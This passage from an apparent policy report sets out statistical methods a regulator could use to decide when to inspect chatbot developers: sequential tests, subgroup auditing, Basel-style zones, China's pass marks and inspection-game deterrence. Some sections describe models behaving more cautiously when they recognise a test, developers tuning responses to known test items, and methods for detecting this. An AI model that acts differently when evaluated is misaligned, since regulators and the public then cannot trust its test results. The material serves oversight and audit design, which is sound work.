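If a chatbot fails the first three tests, the ratio reaches 27 and triggers an alarm. If it never fails, the ratio falls below 0.105 at the 111th test, which clears the chatbot. Each failure cancels out about 54 acceptable answers, so a chatbot that fails once needs 166 tests to be cleared. Four failures trigger an alarm if they all come within the first 77 tests.

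On average, this test takes somewhat more than 200 requests whether the true failure rate is 1% or 3%. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about 390. The difference is smaller when a chatbot's failure rate is just under 2%. The test then takes 300 requests or more on average, because the results don't clearly favour either 1% or 3%. Some tests would go on for much longer, so the regulator should set a maximum number of requests in advance and decide what to conclude if a test reaches it without a result.

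Clearing a chatbot after 111 good answers means only that the evidence favours a failure rate of 1% over 3% strongly enough to stop testing. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as about 2.7%, so the chatbot may not meet the 1% limit. The requests also have to come in random order, because a tester who began with the easiest ones would clear almost any chatbot.

### Why an ordinary test does not allow this

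Wald's limits account for the regulator checking the results after every answer, but ordinary significance tests do not. Suppose a regulator using such a test raised an alarm as soon as the results so far would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the tolerated failure rate of 1%. One failure in the first five requests would be enough, as would two in the first 35 or three in the first 82. Each of these results is unlikely by itself, but because the regulator checks after every answer, a chatbot that fails at exactly the tolerated rate would trigger an alarm within 300 requests about 16% of the time, more than three times as often as the regulator intended.

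The problem gets worse as testing continues. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. A regulator makes the same mistake less obviously if it finds six failures in 300 requests and sends another 100 "to make sure". If it would have stopped testing and ordered an inspection after a seventh failure in the first 300, the extra requests give a sound chatbot a second chance to cross the threshold.

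### Betting against the safeguards

Testers often want to change their questions as well as stop early. After two failures in Polish, for example, it is natural to try more requests in Polish. The result is a targeted sample, so neither the seven-failure rule nor Wald's test of the overall rate applies. Zhou and colleagues' method is designed for this kind of search. It tests two hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that the system meets the required standard in every subgroup that makes up at least a stated share of the population, such as 5%. Rejecting it means that there is a weak subgroup.
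- The auditor's hypothesis is that, by the time the auditor has used a set budget of tests, the search will have settled on subgroups where the system falls short. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The auditor tests whether the system meets the standard in every subgroup by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and, before each answer, bets that the system is below standard in a subgroup it has chosen. In the simplest version, the stake changes in the same way as Wald's likelihood ratio. If the standard allows a 1% failure rate and the auditor bets that the rate is 3%, a failure triples the stake and an acceptable answer reduces it by about 2%. If the system meets the standard in every subgroup, no betting strategy makes money on average.

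Statisticians call the changing stake an e-process. If the hypothesis is true, the stake has at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. To limit false alarms to 5%, the auditor therefore waits until the stake reaches 20. If a stake of 1 grew to 20 more than one time in twenty, the bets would make money on average, which cannot happen if the hypothesis is true. This argument holds no matter which subgroups the auditor picks or when the auditor stops.

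Testing the auditor's hypothesis takes longer because the auditor might still find a weakness with its next request until the budget runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then. Once the auditor has used the budget, it starts betting instead that the system will meet the standard in the subgroups the auditor chooses.

A test of the method used 448 difficult science questions and simulated results rather than a real model's answers. The required accuracy was 85%. One simulated model had no weak subgroup, while others did badly in chemistry to varying degrees. An automated auditor used each result to estimate where errors were likely and choose the next question. It found the weakness much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. An auditor given the weak subgroup in advance could finish after 15 to 25 answers. No method reported a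 weakness in the model without a weak subgroup.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. Eleven of the 28 categories fell below the 83% standard. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and the best version of the method beat every alternative except an auditor that had been told which categories to check.

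The worse the weakness, the fewer tests a regulator would need. In the earlier example of a stratified sample, the chatbot failed on about 12% of requests in languages other than English. An auditor that tested only those requests, betting on a 12% failure rate against a standard of 1%, would need roughly 20 tests on average to reach a stake of 20. A subgroup with a 3% failure rate would take about 250.

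Finding a weak subgroup doesn't show that the overall failure rate is above 1%, so the regulator has to decide beforehand whether a weak subgroup is reason enough to inspect. The guarantee also requires the auditor to draw requests at random within each subgroup and to know roughly how common the subgroup is. If the auditor invents the requests, a weakness it finds may affect much less than 5% of the population.

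A pass is harder to interpret than an alarm. In the simulations, auditors with poor search strategies often passed models that had a real weakness. These passes were not statistical errors, because the models did pass the audits that were run. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass can count as evidence that no weak subgroup exists only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find one wherever it existed. A regulator should therefore find out how the auditor searched before accepting a pass as a reason not to inspect.

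### Calculating the threshold from costs

A regulator can calculate the threshold from the loss each kind of mistake causes, instead of using the conventional 5% error rate. In the invented figures used earlier, an inspection counts as a loss of 1 unit, and a fault does 30 units of harm if ignored, or 2 units while inspectors are at work. Inspecting a sound developer therefore wastes 1 unit. Inspecting one that is at fault reduces the loss from 30 units to 3, saving 27. The inspection is worthwhile on average if the odds that the developer is at fault are higher than 1 to 27.

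In the earlier example, ten of 200 products had faulty safeguards, so the odds that a product is faulty are 1 to 19 before testing. Suppose that faulty products fail on 3% of requests and sound ones on 1%. (In reality, a fault may not raise the failure rate, and a sound developer can have a high one.) An inspection is justified if the odds after testing exceed 1 to 27, so the results must multiply the original odds by more than 19/27, or about 0.7. Five failures in 300 requests multiply the odds by 0.59 and six multiply them by 1.8, so the best threshold is six failures.

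| Failures needed for an inspection | Needless inspections | Missed faults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67 | 0.2 | 102 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.5 | 79 |
| 6 | 16 | 1.1 | 76 |
| 7 | 6 | 2.0 | 91 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 119 |

The threshold of seven is somewhat too high under these assumptions. It would be right if only 1% of products were faulty. If a missed fault did 1,000 units of harm instead of 30, two failures would be enough to justify an inspection. But the total cost hardly differs between thresholds of five and six, so the regulator doesn't need precise cost estimates to make a reasonable choice.

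Staff numbers may matter more. A threshold of six leads to about 25 inspections, and a threshold of seven leads to about 14. A regulator with staff for only 15 has to use seven or accept a backlog, during which faults do more harm than the calculation assumes.

The regulator also has to allow for the time between an alarm and a repair. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues has to act before its estimate of expected harm exceeds its limit. It assumes repairs take up to a month, so it checks whether the risk would stay below the limit for the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Similarly, if the public can bear a failure rate of at most 3% and the rate could rise by a percentage point during an inspection, the regulator should be able to reliably detect a rate of 2%. The seven-failure rule can't do that, so the regulator would need about 1,000 requests instead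 of 300.

### Severe failures and sudden changes

For some harms, one confirmed failure should be enough to trigger an inspection. Suppose the regulator would tolerate detailed help with a biological weapon on at most one in 100,000 relevant requests. At that rate, a sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of containing such an answer, so this rule would cause fewer false alarms than the seven-failure rule. The failure must be confirmed because an automatic judge could easily flag several harmless answers among 300. The rule would still miss many rare failures. Even if the failure rate were one in 1,000, a hundred times the limit, a sample of 300 would usually contain none.

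Red teaming needs a different unit, since the number of failures depends on how long the testers keep trying. Clymer and colleagues record how many harmful requests each tester fulfils in a given amount of time spent evading the safeguards. A regulator could use the same measurements as a trigger, for instance by inspecting if a skilled tester obtains usable help within ten hours. The regulator would have to specify the testers' skills and resources beforehand, because a better-funded team would get through sooner.

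A regulator can also compare a chatbot with its own past results. Suppose it failed on none of 300 requests last quarter and on six of 300 comparable requests this quarter. Six is below the threshold of seven. But if the failure rate had stayed the same, each failure would have been equally likely to occur in either quarter, and the chance of all six occurring in the second would be 1 in 64, or 1.6%. This is good evidence that the failure rate has risen, perhaps because an update disabled a filter.

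A trigger based on sudden change should not replace the absolute one. A developer whose safeguards have always been poor would never set it off, and one whose safeguards got slightly worse every quarter might not either. It can also penalise good performance, since a chatbot whose failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% has become five times worse but is still within the absolute limit. After a sudden change, it is therefore better to draw a fresh sample and ask the developer what it changed than to send inspectors immediately.

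### Zones instead of a single line

So far the regulator has presumed that the safeguards are adequate until the results suggest otherwise. Feng and colleagues presume the opposite, that a model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certify the model only if the evidence rules this out. With 300 requests, a 1% limit and a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model, a model must get through every request without a failure to be certified. Even a model with a failure rate of 0.5% would be denied certification about 78% of the time.

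The stricter presumption may suit a decision about releasing a dangerous system, but a regulator that used it to trigger inspections would inspect most of the industry. The two rules also leave a wide range of results uncertain. One to six failures would neither show that the chatbot meets the limit nor trigger an alarm.

Bank regulators have a formal way of handling such results. Many banks use their own models to estimate their possible trading losses. Each day the model produces a figure that losses should exceed on only 1% of days, and a day with a bigger loss counts as an exception. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts banks into three zones by their number of exceptions in the last 250 trading days. An accurate model would average 2.5 exceptions over that period.

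| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if losses exceed the figure on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, considered a single threshold but rejected it in favor of zones. A threshold of five exceptions would flag 10.8% of accurate models. A threshold of ten would flag hardly any of them but would miss 77.9% of the models in the last column. Zones let the supervisor respond mildly to results that either kind of model could easily produce, and firmly to results that an accurate model would almost never produce.

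In the green zone, supervisors normally do nothing. In the yellow zone, the 1996 rules presume that the bank must hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. The extra amount rises with each exception from five to nine. The Committee wrote that it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", so banks should document and explain each exception. In the red zone, the capital requirement goes up almost automatically and the supervisor starts to investigate.

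The size and cause of exceptions matter as well as their number. Supervisors should worry more about a loss far above the model's figure than one slightly above it. They may also treat ten exceptions differently if all of them came from one market upheaval, just as a single successful template can produce several chatbot failures.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version that took effect in January 2023, still uses the same numbers of exceptions as boundaries, though the yellow zone is now called amber. The consequences are firmer, as supervisors "will" impose a higher capital requirement in the amber zone. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing the data for a bad day.

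For 300 requests and a 1% limit, the Committee's formula would put up to five failures in the green zone, six to ten in the yellow and 11 or more in the red. An AI regulator could respond to a yellow result with a fresh sample and written questions, and to a red one with an immediate inspection. A chatbot that fails on 5% of requests would land in the red zone about 89% of the time, while one that fails on the tolerated 1% would land there about once in 4,000 samples.

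The regulator should be more careful about copying the consequences in the Basel rules, under which a bad count can cost a bank money before anyone has found the cause. This is easier to defend for banks than for AI developers with a duty of reasonable care, because banks' models have to meet a numerical standard and extra capital protects against losses while the supervisor investigates.

### China's pass marks

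China uses fixed pass marks for AI services. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025 and supports the filing and registration of services. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting separatism to infringing copyright. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly.

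With a pass mark, the tester compares the sample result directly with the limit and leaves no margin for chance. The number of wrong decisions depends on how many answers the tester samples. The table shows the approximate chance of passing with 300 answers and with 2,000, which would be one for each question in the smallest permitted bank.

| True share of unacceptable answers | Chance of passing with 300 answers | Chance of passing with 2,000 answers |
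|---|---|---|
| 8% | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 9% | 76% | 94% |
| 10% | 55% | 52% |
| 11% | 33% | 8% |
| 12% | 16% | 0.3% |

A model exactly at the limit passes about half the time, however large the sample. With 2,000 answers, serious mistakes are rare for models more than about a percentage point away from the limit. For models closer than that, the regulator has to decide which mistake it would rather make. To wrongly fail a model at the limit only 5% of the time, it would have to allow up to about 222 unacceptable answers in 2,000. To wrongly pass it only 5% of the time, it could allow no more than about 177. The pass mark of 200 is halfway between these and favors neither the company nor the public.

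The standard sets a stricter pass mark for training data. People must check at least 4,000 randomly selected items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A collection with 3.5% unacceptable items would fail this check about 4% of the time, and one with 4.5% would pass about 7% of the time. So if the checkers make no mistakes, the error rates are fairly low even half a percentage point from the 4% limit. Automatic tools must also check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of what they check must be acceptable.

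Even with a large sample, an overall score can hide failures on particular risks. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the standard's first two categories, and at least 20 on each of the others. If a bank of 2,000 had 50 questions each on terrorism and ethnic hatred, a model could give unacceptable answers to all 100 and still score 95% by answering every other question acceptably. The overall score gives each of those 100 answers the same weight as a breach of business ethics. Scoring each risk separately would help, but a model with a perfect score on 50 questions could still have a true rate of unacceptable answers of almost 6% on that risk.

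A 10% allowance is also stricter than it may sound if the questions are hard, and the standard defines the test questions used in training as ones that can draw out risky output. To guard against excessive refusal, the standard also requires companies to have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not refuse, including questions about China's political system, history and religious beliefs.

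These marks help to decide whether a service can operate. A regulator deciding only whether to inspect could use the same tests with a lower limit or with zones, and could worry less about a company narrowly failing by chance.

### Who sets the threshold, and when it changes

How much harm the public should tolerate is a political question, so legislators should answer it or give the regulator clear instructions. The sample size and threshold that follow from the answer are technical, and the regulator needs to be able to adjust them as models and budgets change. But a technical change can hide a political choice. A regulator that raises the threshold from six failures to ten to reduce false alarms also accepts that it will miss many more faults.

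Companies have useful knowledge but also an interest in lenient rules. The organisations that drafted the Chinese standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities and government bodies. The Basel Committee based its method on tests that many banks already used. Neither fact shows that the rules are too weak, and a regulator that consulted nobody might set a threshold that couldn't be measured. Publishing the operating characteristic curve would help outsiders judge the threshold by showing how often a chatbot at two or three times the limit would fail to trigger an alarm.

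A written record of the regulator's error rates and cost estimates would also help courts, because the regulator could at least show why it chose seven failures instead of four. According to Mougán and colleagues, EU law gives regulators some discretion over proportionality when the question requires a complex assessment of evidence that a judge could not make better in hindsight. They warn that, without agreed methods for deciding how much testing is justified, regulators have to rely more on value judgements and may demand too much or too little.

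The regulator can publish the threshold and keep the test requests secret, because a developer can't exploit the number seven without knowing which requests to prepare for. The Basel zones and the Chinese pass marks are both public. The main objection to publishing the threshold is that developers will aim to do just well enough, but the seven-failure rule gives them a reason to do better than the limit. With four tests a year, a chatbot that fails on 1% of requests has about a 12% chance of at least one alarm, compared with about 0.4% for one that fails on 0.5%.

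The regulator should review the threshold on a schedule and whenever something in the calculation changes. For example, inspections may show that faults are more common than the regulator assumed, or a new model may be able to do far more harm when its safeguards fail. An unchanged pass mark also gradually becomes stricter if testers replace easy requests with harder ones every month, as the Chinese standard allows.

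To update its estimate of how common faults are, the regulator needs results from routine inspections as well as those triggered by alarms. If it inspects only after six or more failures, it never learns how many developers with two or three failures are also at fault. A new threshold should apply only to samples drawn after the regulator announces it. Otherwise the regulator could find six failures at a company it already distrusted and then set the threshold at six to justify an inspection.

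## When developers know they may be sampled

The calculations so far assume that the developer treats the regulator's 300 requests like anyone else's. A developer that expects a test has reasons to treat the regulator's requests differently. It can also do so by accident, so a regulator that notices a difference still has to find out why.

### How a sample stops representing normal service

| What changes | How it can happen without any intent to deceive | What the regulator can compare |
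|---|---|---|
| Recognised testers get better treatment | Staff pay extra attention to the regulator's account | Results from declared and ordinary accounts |
| Repairs cover only known test items | Engineers fix the examples they were shown | Old requests and new ones about the same hazard |
| Conduct is good only on test dates | Yearly maintenance happens shortly before the yearly test | Announced dates and randomly chosen ones |
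| The data are thin | The product has few users in the group of interest | The developer's figures and the regulator's own sample |
| A different model answers | The developer moves some traffic to a cheaper model | Answers to the same requests at different times |
| The model itself behaves differently under test | Training happened to make it more careful with requests that look like tests | Test-like requests and ones that resemble ordinary use |

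In the last case, the developer may not know about the difference. That doesn't necessarily excuse the developer, since a duty to have adequate safeguards may include checking whether they work outside tests.

A developer can hide a high failure rate by fixing its chatbot's responses to test requests it has already seen. Suppose a chatbot fails on 3% of hazardous requests, and half of the regulator's 300 requests come from an earlier test. The developer can read those in its logs, unless the regulator can have logging disabled, as the European Commission can. If the developer fixes only the responses to those requests, the failure rate across all hazardous requests hardly changes. But the chance of seven or more failures in the sample, which would trigger an inspection, drops from 80% to about 17%.

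The regulator can guard against this by counting failures on old and new requests separately. If the old and new halves were equally difficult and the chatbot failed five times, the chance that all five failures would be on new requests is one in 32. Using only new requests is safer still, but it costs more and makes results harder to compare from year to year.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The best-known case of a product behaving differently under test involved diesel cars. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars while driving them around California for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. Two Volkswagens that met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory emitted roughly 5 to 35 times that limit on the road. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

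The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled about half a million cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the gap. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test and fully ran the emission controls only during that test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

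Neither kind of test alone would have revealed this. The laboratory results were good, and high emissions on the road might have been due to hills or heavy traffic. The regulators became suspicious because the same cars gave such different results in the two settings, and establishing the cause still took 16 months. An AI regulator can make the same comparison by sending part of its sample through ordinary accounts, as GAO's investigators did. The Volkswagen case also suggests that the regulator needs some way to insist on an explanation, because the company offered several wrong ones before the right one.

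### Burnat and Davidson's simulated company

Regulators often rely partly on figures that companies report about themselves. This gives a company further choices, such as which period to report on and how much data to include. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated such choices to see which kinds of audit would catch them. All the data are synthetic, so the simulation can't show how often real companies make these choices.

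In each of 12 rounds, the simulated company reports a rate that it would like to look high. (For an AI developer, this might be the share of hazardous requests that its safeguards stop.) The true rate wanders a little from round to round. Burnat and Davidson gave the company five ways of reporting it misleadingly:

- It reports the figure from two rounds earlier.
- It always adds 5 percentage points.
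- It makes five estimates and reports the highest.
- When the true rate is below 40%, it bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds 5 points.
- It reports honestly in rounds that it knows the auditor will check and adds 5 points in the others.

In the rounds that the auditor checks, it learns the true rate and compares it with the report. It objects if the gap is too large to be sampling error:

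|reported rate − true rate| > *ε* + 1.96 × √(reported rate × (1 − reported rate) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of cases the report is based on, and *ε* is any extra tolerance the auditor allows, which was zero in the main experiments.

Suppose the company reports a rate of 50%, which is off by 5 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the right-hand side is about 3.1 points, so the auditor objects. With 100 cases, it is about 9.8 points, so the auditor accepts the same misstatement. The company can therefore avoid an objection by providing weaker evidence. By the same formula, the auditor would object only if the company reported on at least 385 cases.

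The first four of the five audit policies were a single check, a check every third round, four checks in random rounds, and a check every third round with a minimum of 500 cases. The company knew these schedules in advance. The fifth policy scheduled two checks and added a check in every later round if the auditor saw a gap above 4 points. The company knew the two scheduled dates and the rule for adding more checks.

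The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor objected, over 30 runs of each combination. A run in which the auditor never objected counts as 12 rounds.

| How the company reports | One check | Every third round | Four random rounds | Every third round, minimum 500 cases | More checks after a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old figures | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Always adds 5 points | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
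| Highest of five estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Fewer cases, adds 5 points | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Adds 5 points only when unchecked | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

(The runs with fewer cases began at a true rate of 30%, so that the company would use that strategy in every round. The others began at 50%.)

Only the requirement for a minimum number of cases caught the company that thinned its data. Under the policy of adding checks, the auditor noticed the gap and went on to check eight rounds, but accepted each gap because it was small enough on its own. It seems the auditor could have avoided this failure by pooling the reports. Eight reports of 100 cases contain 800 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 3.3 points for a rate around 35%, so the auditor would usually object to a constant misstatement of 5 points.

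But a minimum also flags honest companies that have few cases. A small developer, for example, may not have 500 hazardous requests in Estonian to report on. The regulator could then send its own requests instead of treating the small number as suspicious.

No policy caught the company that misreported only in unchecked rounds, because the company knew which rounds the auditor would check, even when the auditor chose them at random. Burnat and Davidson then kept the random dates secret and tested two other strategies. In one, the company added 5 points in every round. In the other, it guessed which rounds the auditor would check. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first and 2.1 for the second. A regulator can therefore publish how often it tests, but it should keep the dates secret.

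The simulated auditor also objected to some honest reports. When an honest company's figures contained ordinary sampling error, about 5% of checks led to an objection, and the chance of at least one objection over four checks was between 16% and 20%. A stricter threshold reduced that chance to 6.5% or less. But with checks every third round, it also delayed detection of the company that picked its highest estimate, from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

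Burnat and Davidson chose many of the settings, including the tenfold drop in the number of cases, so that the strategies would have an effect. Their auditor learns the true rate exactly, which no real auditor can. The company has no costs or profits and never changes its strategy after an objection, so the simulation can't show whether any of these strategies would be worth using.

### Unusual patterns of answers

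A regulator can also check the answers for signs of special behaviour. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from exam statistics. If a pupil gets the hardest questions right and the easiest ones wrong, an examiner has reason to look into it, even if the total score is ordinary.

The method estimates how hard each question is from the answers of many models. It then calculates the probability that a particular model passes a particular question, for example by refusing a harmful request:

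P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The model's overall level is *θ*, and the question's difficulty is *b*. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of passing. The number *a* measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Once the tester knows these numbers, they can calculate how likely a model's whole set of answers is, given its level, and flag the model if the set is very unlikely.

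Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the numbers from 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks. To test the detection method, they told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every question, only to questions about one type of harm, or only to questions containing a certain phrase. They set the cut-off to flag the most unusual 10% of 171 ordinary models, so the false-positive rate was 10%.

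The method flagged 90% of the runs in which models were cautious about one type of harm and 97% of those with the special phrase, but only 35% of the runs in which models were cautious on every question. A model that becomes more careful on every question looks like a model that is always that careful, so its pattern of answers isn't unusual.

Detecting uniform caution requires a record of the model's earlier behavior. Comparing each model with its previous level on 40 questions detected 84% of the runs with uniform caution. Together, the two checks caught between 94% and 97% of runs of each kind, but using both also raises the false alarms of both. The comparison with earlier behavior also can't distinguish caution during the test from a real improvement in the developer's safeguards since the earlier measurement.

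A third check compares answers to individual questions, which can reveal that a different model is behind the interface. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 16 services again and matched them to earlier records using 500 questions. They correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. Within two months, one service's results changed on 33.6% of the questions in a test of truthfulness, when resampling alone was expected to change about 2%. But when they repeated that test on the same services, results typically differed on 25% of questions, because the judge grading the answers was sensitive to small changes in wording. On another test with a steadier judge, results typically differed on 2.8% of questions. A regulator should therefore measure how much a service's results normally vary before concluding that the model has changed.

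If ten of 200 products behave differently under test, and the method catches nine of them with a false-positive rate of 10%, it will also wrongly flag 19 others, so about two-thirds of the flags will be wrong. It is therefore sensible to retest flagged products with requests that look more like ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method on models that were following an instruction, and have not shown that it would catch a model trained to avoid detection.

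### What makes skimping worthwhile

Better detection makes gaming harder, but a developer's decision also depends on what it could gain and lose. Suppose a developer gains *g* by skimping on its safeguards and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. Let *q* be the probability of an inspection and *d* the probability that an inspection finds the fault. On average, skimping earns the developer

*g* − *q* × *d* × *L*

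The developer does better by keeping its safeguards adequate when *q* × *d* × *L* is greater than *g*, where *q* is the probability of an inspection, *d* is the probability that an inspection finds a fault, *L* is the developer's loss if caught, and *g* is its gain from skimping. If the developer would gain 2 units by skimping and lose 20 if caught, and inspectors find 80% of faults, the regulator has to inspect with a probability of more than 2 / (0.8 × 20), or 12.5%.

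With these invented figures, deterring a developer that gains 5 units by skimping would take an inspection probability above 31%. If it gained more than 16, even a certain inspection would not deter it. The formula assumes that the developer chose to skimp, but many faults come from neglect or honest mistakes. A company that doesn't know its filter has stopped working can't weigh the risk of being caught.

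### Why a higher penalty may not reduce faults

Raising the penalty, the easy solution under the formula, may only lead the regulator to inspect less. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game, in which each side chooses its best response to the other. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes a version in which inspectors sometimes overlook a violation, as they do here.

With the same invented costs as before, an inspection costs the regulator 1 unit and finding a fault saves 28 (30 units of harm minus the 2 done during the inspection). If a share *f* of developers skimp, and skimping always creates a fault, an inspection saves *f* × 0.8 × 28 units on average. An inspection therefore saves more than it costs only if *f* is above about 4.5%.

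Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If every developer behaved well, the regulator would save money by not inspecting, and then developers would start to skimp. If they all skimped, the regulator would inspect them all, and they would stop. The only stable combination is a mixed equilibrium, in which the regulator inspects 12.5% of the time, 4.5% of developers skimp, and neither side can do better by changing its behaviour.

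Suppose a new law doubles the penalty to 40 units. At the old inspection rate, nobody would skimp, so inspectors would find nothing and the regulator would inspect less often. Skimping becomes worthwhile again once the inspection rate falls below 6.25%. The share of developers who skimp returns to 4.5%, because that is still the level at which the regulator neither gains nor loses, on average, by inspecting.

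| Change | Inspection rate | Share of developers that skimp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| Penalty doubles | 6.25% | 4.5% |
| Inspections cost half as much | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| Inspectors find every fault | 10% | 3.6% |

In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) argue that penalties matter more than this analysis implies. They simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copied more successful members of their own group. Chance fluctuations eventually eliminated either crime or honesty, and crime was more likely to disappear when penalties were high. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also worked well, while intermediate penalties worked worst. When inspectors were very scarce compared with citizens, the size of the penalty made no difference.

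I would not be accurate to treat these simulated citizens as AI developers, who can think of skimping without seeing a competitor do it.

People in the simulation only copy one another, so a behaviour that dies out cannot return. The result is therefore weak evidence that high penalties alone would keep developers honest.

The same problem appears when both sides are AI models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve programming problems and another to check its work. In their analysis, harsher penalties for the solver weaken the checker's incentive to check. Their remedy is a controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards, and it reduced confident but wrong answers on programming tests by as much as 52%. A legislature can similarly change what inspectors are rewarded for. An agency whose budget depends on the number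 of faults it finds will be tempted to stop inspecting when developers behave well.

### Committing in advance

The regulator can avoid the mixed equilibrium by committing to an inspection rate before developers decide whether to skimp. Suppose it announces that it will inspect each product with a probability of 13% a year, and developers believe it. A developer that skimps would then lose 2.08 units on average and gain only 2, so no developer that makes this calculation will skimp.

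With 200 products, the regulator carries out about 26 inspections a year, which cost 26 units. In the mixed equilibrium, about nine products would be faulty, and harm and inspections together would cost about 268 units. Von Stengel (2014) calls this advantage "inspector leadership" in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The inspector can use the same random schedule as before but gets a better result because the other side knows the inspector won't cut back.

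The announced rate should be somewhat above the threshold. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) illustrates why with an agency that pays 1 unit to some applicants and 2 to others. An applicant who falsely claims the larger payment loses 4 units if audited. Lying therefore earns 2 − 4*p*, where *p* is the probability of an audit, and honesty earns 1, so the two are equal when *p* is 25%. At exactly that rate, everyone might still lie, and the agency's payoff would be 0.25. At a slightly higher rate, everyone is honest and the payoff is almost 1.9. A real regulator doesn't know exactly what developers gain by skimping on safeguards, so it needs a larger margin than this example suggests.

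Commitment also makes higher penalties useful. Das and colleagues prove that if the penalty rises, the agency can reduce its audits in proportion without changing anyone's behaviour. Doubling the penalty would halve the number of inspections needed to keep developers from skimping.

The regulator's promise to inspect is hard to keep. If the policy works, inspectors will find few deliberate faults, and someone will propose spending the money elsewhere. The promise is more believable if the law requires a minimum number of inspections and the regulator publishes how many it has carried out.

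It also matters whether developers can tell when the inspections have run out. In von Stengel's model, a company behaves well only while inspections remain. Suppose the regulator has one inspection to use over four quarters, and the penalty is as large as the gain from a violation. Under the best schedule, the chance of an inspection is 20% in the first quarter. If none has happened, the chance rises to 25% in the second quarter and 33% in the third, and an inspection is certain in the fourth. But if inspectors come in the first quarter, the company knows it can skimp for the rest of the year. Drawing lots separately each quarter avoids this, because a visit in March then doesn't rule out another in June.

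### Routine inspections beside triggered ones

Inspections triggered by alarms would deter skimping well if samples always represented normal service. A product that fails on 3% of hazardous requests has an 80% chance of triggering an inspection under the seven-failure rule. With the figures above, its developer would lose an average of 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.8 units by skimping, far more than the 2 units it would gain.

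But suppose the developer makes the product look as if it fails on only 1% of requests. The chance of an alarm falls to about 3%, and the average loss falls to 0.48 units. Skimping is now worthwhile, and the regulator sees no sign of a problem in its records. Lowering the trigger threshold would help only a little, since the regulator would also have to inspect many sound developers with the same apparent failure rate.

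Random inspections restore the deterrent because the developer can't prevent them by doing well on the sample. If the regulator also inspects a random 10% of products each year, the skimping developer's total chance of inspection is 1 − 0.97 × 0.9, or about 12.7%, just above the 12.5% needed to deter it. This assumes that the developer can't fool the inspectors as easily as it fooled the test. Random inspections can also find faults that cause no failures in the sample, and they show how common faults are among developers that never trigger an alarm.

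For 200 products, this means about 20 routine inspections a year, plus about six caused by false alarms if every product is at the tolerated failure rate. A regulator with staff for only 15 inspections could not do that many. But if the law doubled the penalty to 40 units, a lottery covering 3.5% of products would be enough, and the total would fall to about 13.

The main objection is that routine inspections burden companies even when there is no evidence against them. A lottery at least treats them all alike, and being chosen implies no suspicion. The regulator can also give riskier products a higher chance of selection, as long as every product's chance stays high enough to deter skimping.

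## What a targeted inspection examines

A targeted inspection starts from the specific answers that triggered it, whereas a randomly chosen inspection can start anywhere in the company. Suppose the chatbot in the running example fails on nine of 300 requests, when seven failures are enough to trigger an inspection. The inspectors have to find out why the chatbot gave those nine answers and then decide whether the cause counts as a fault.

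### From nine answers to a cause

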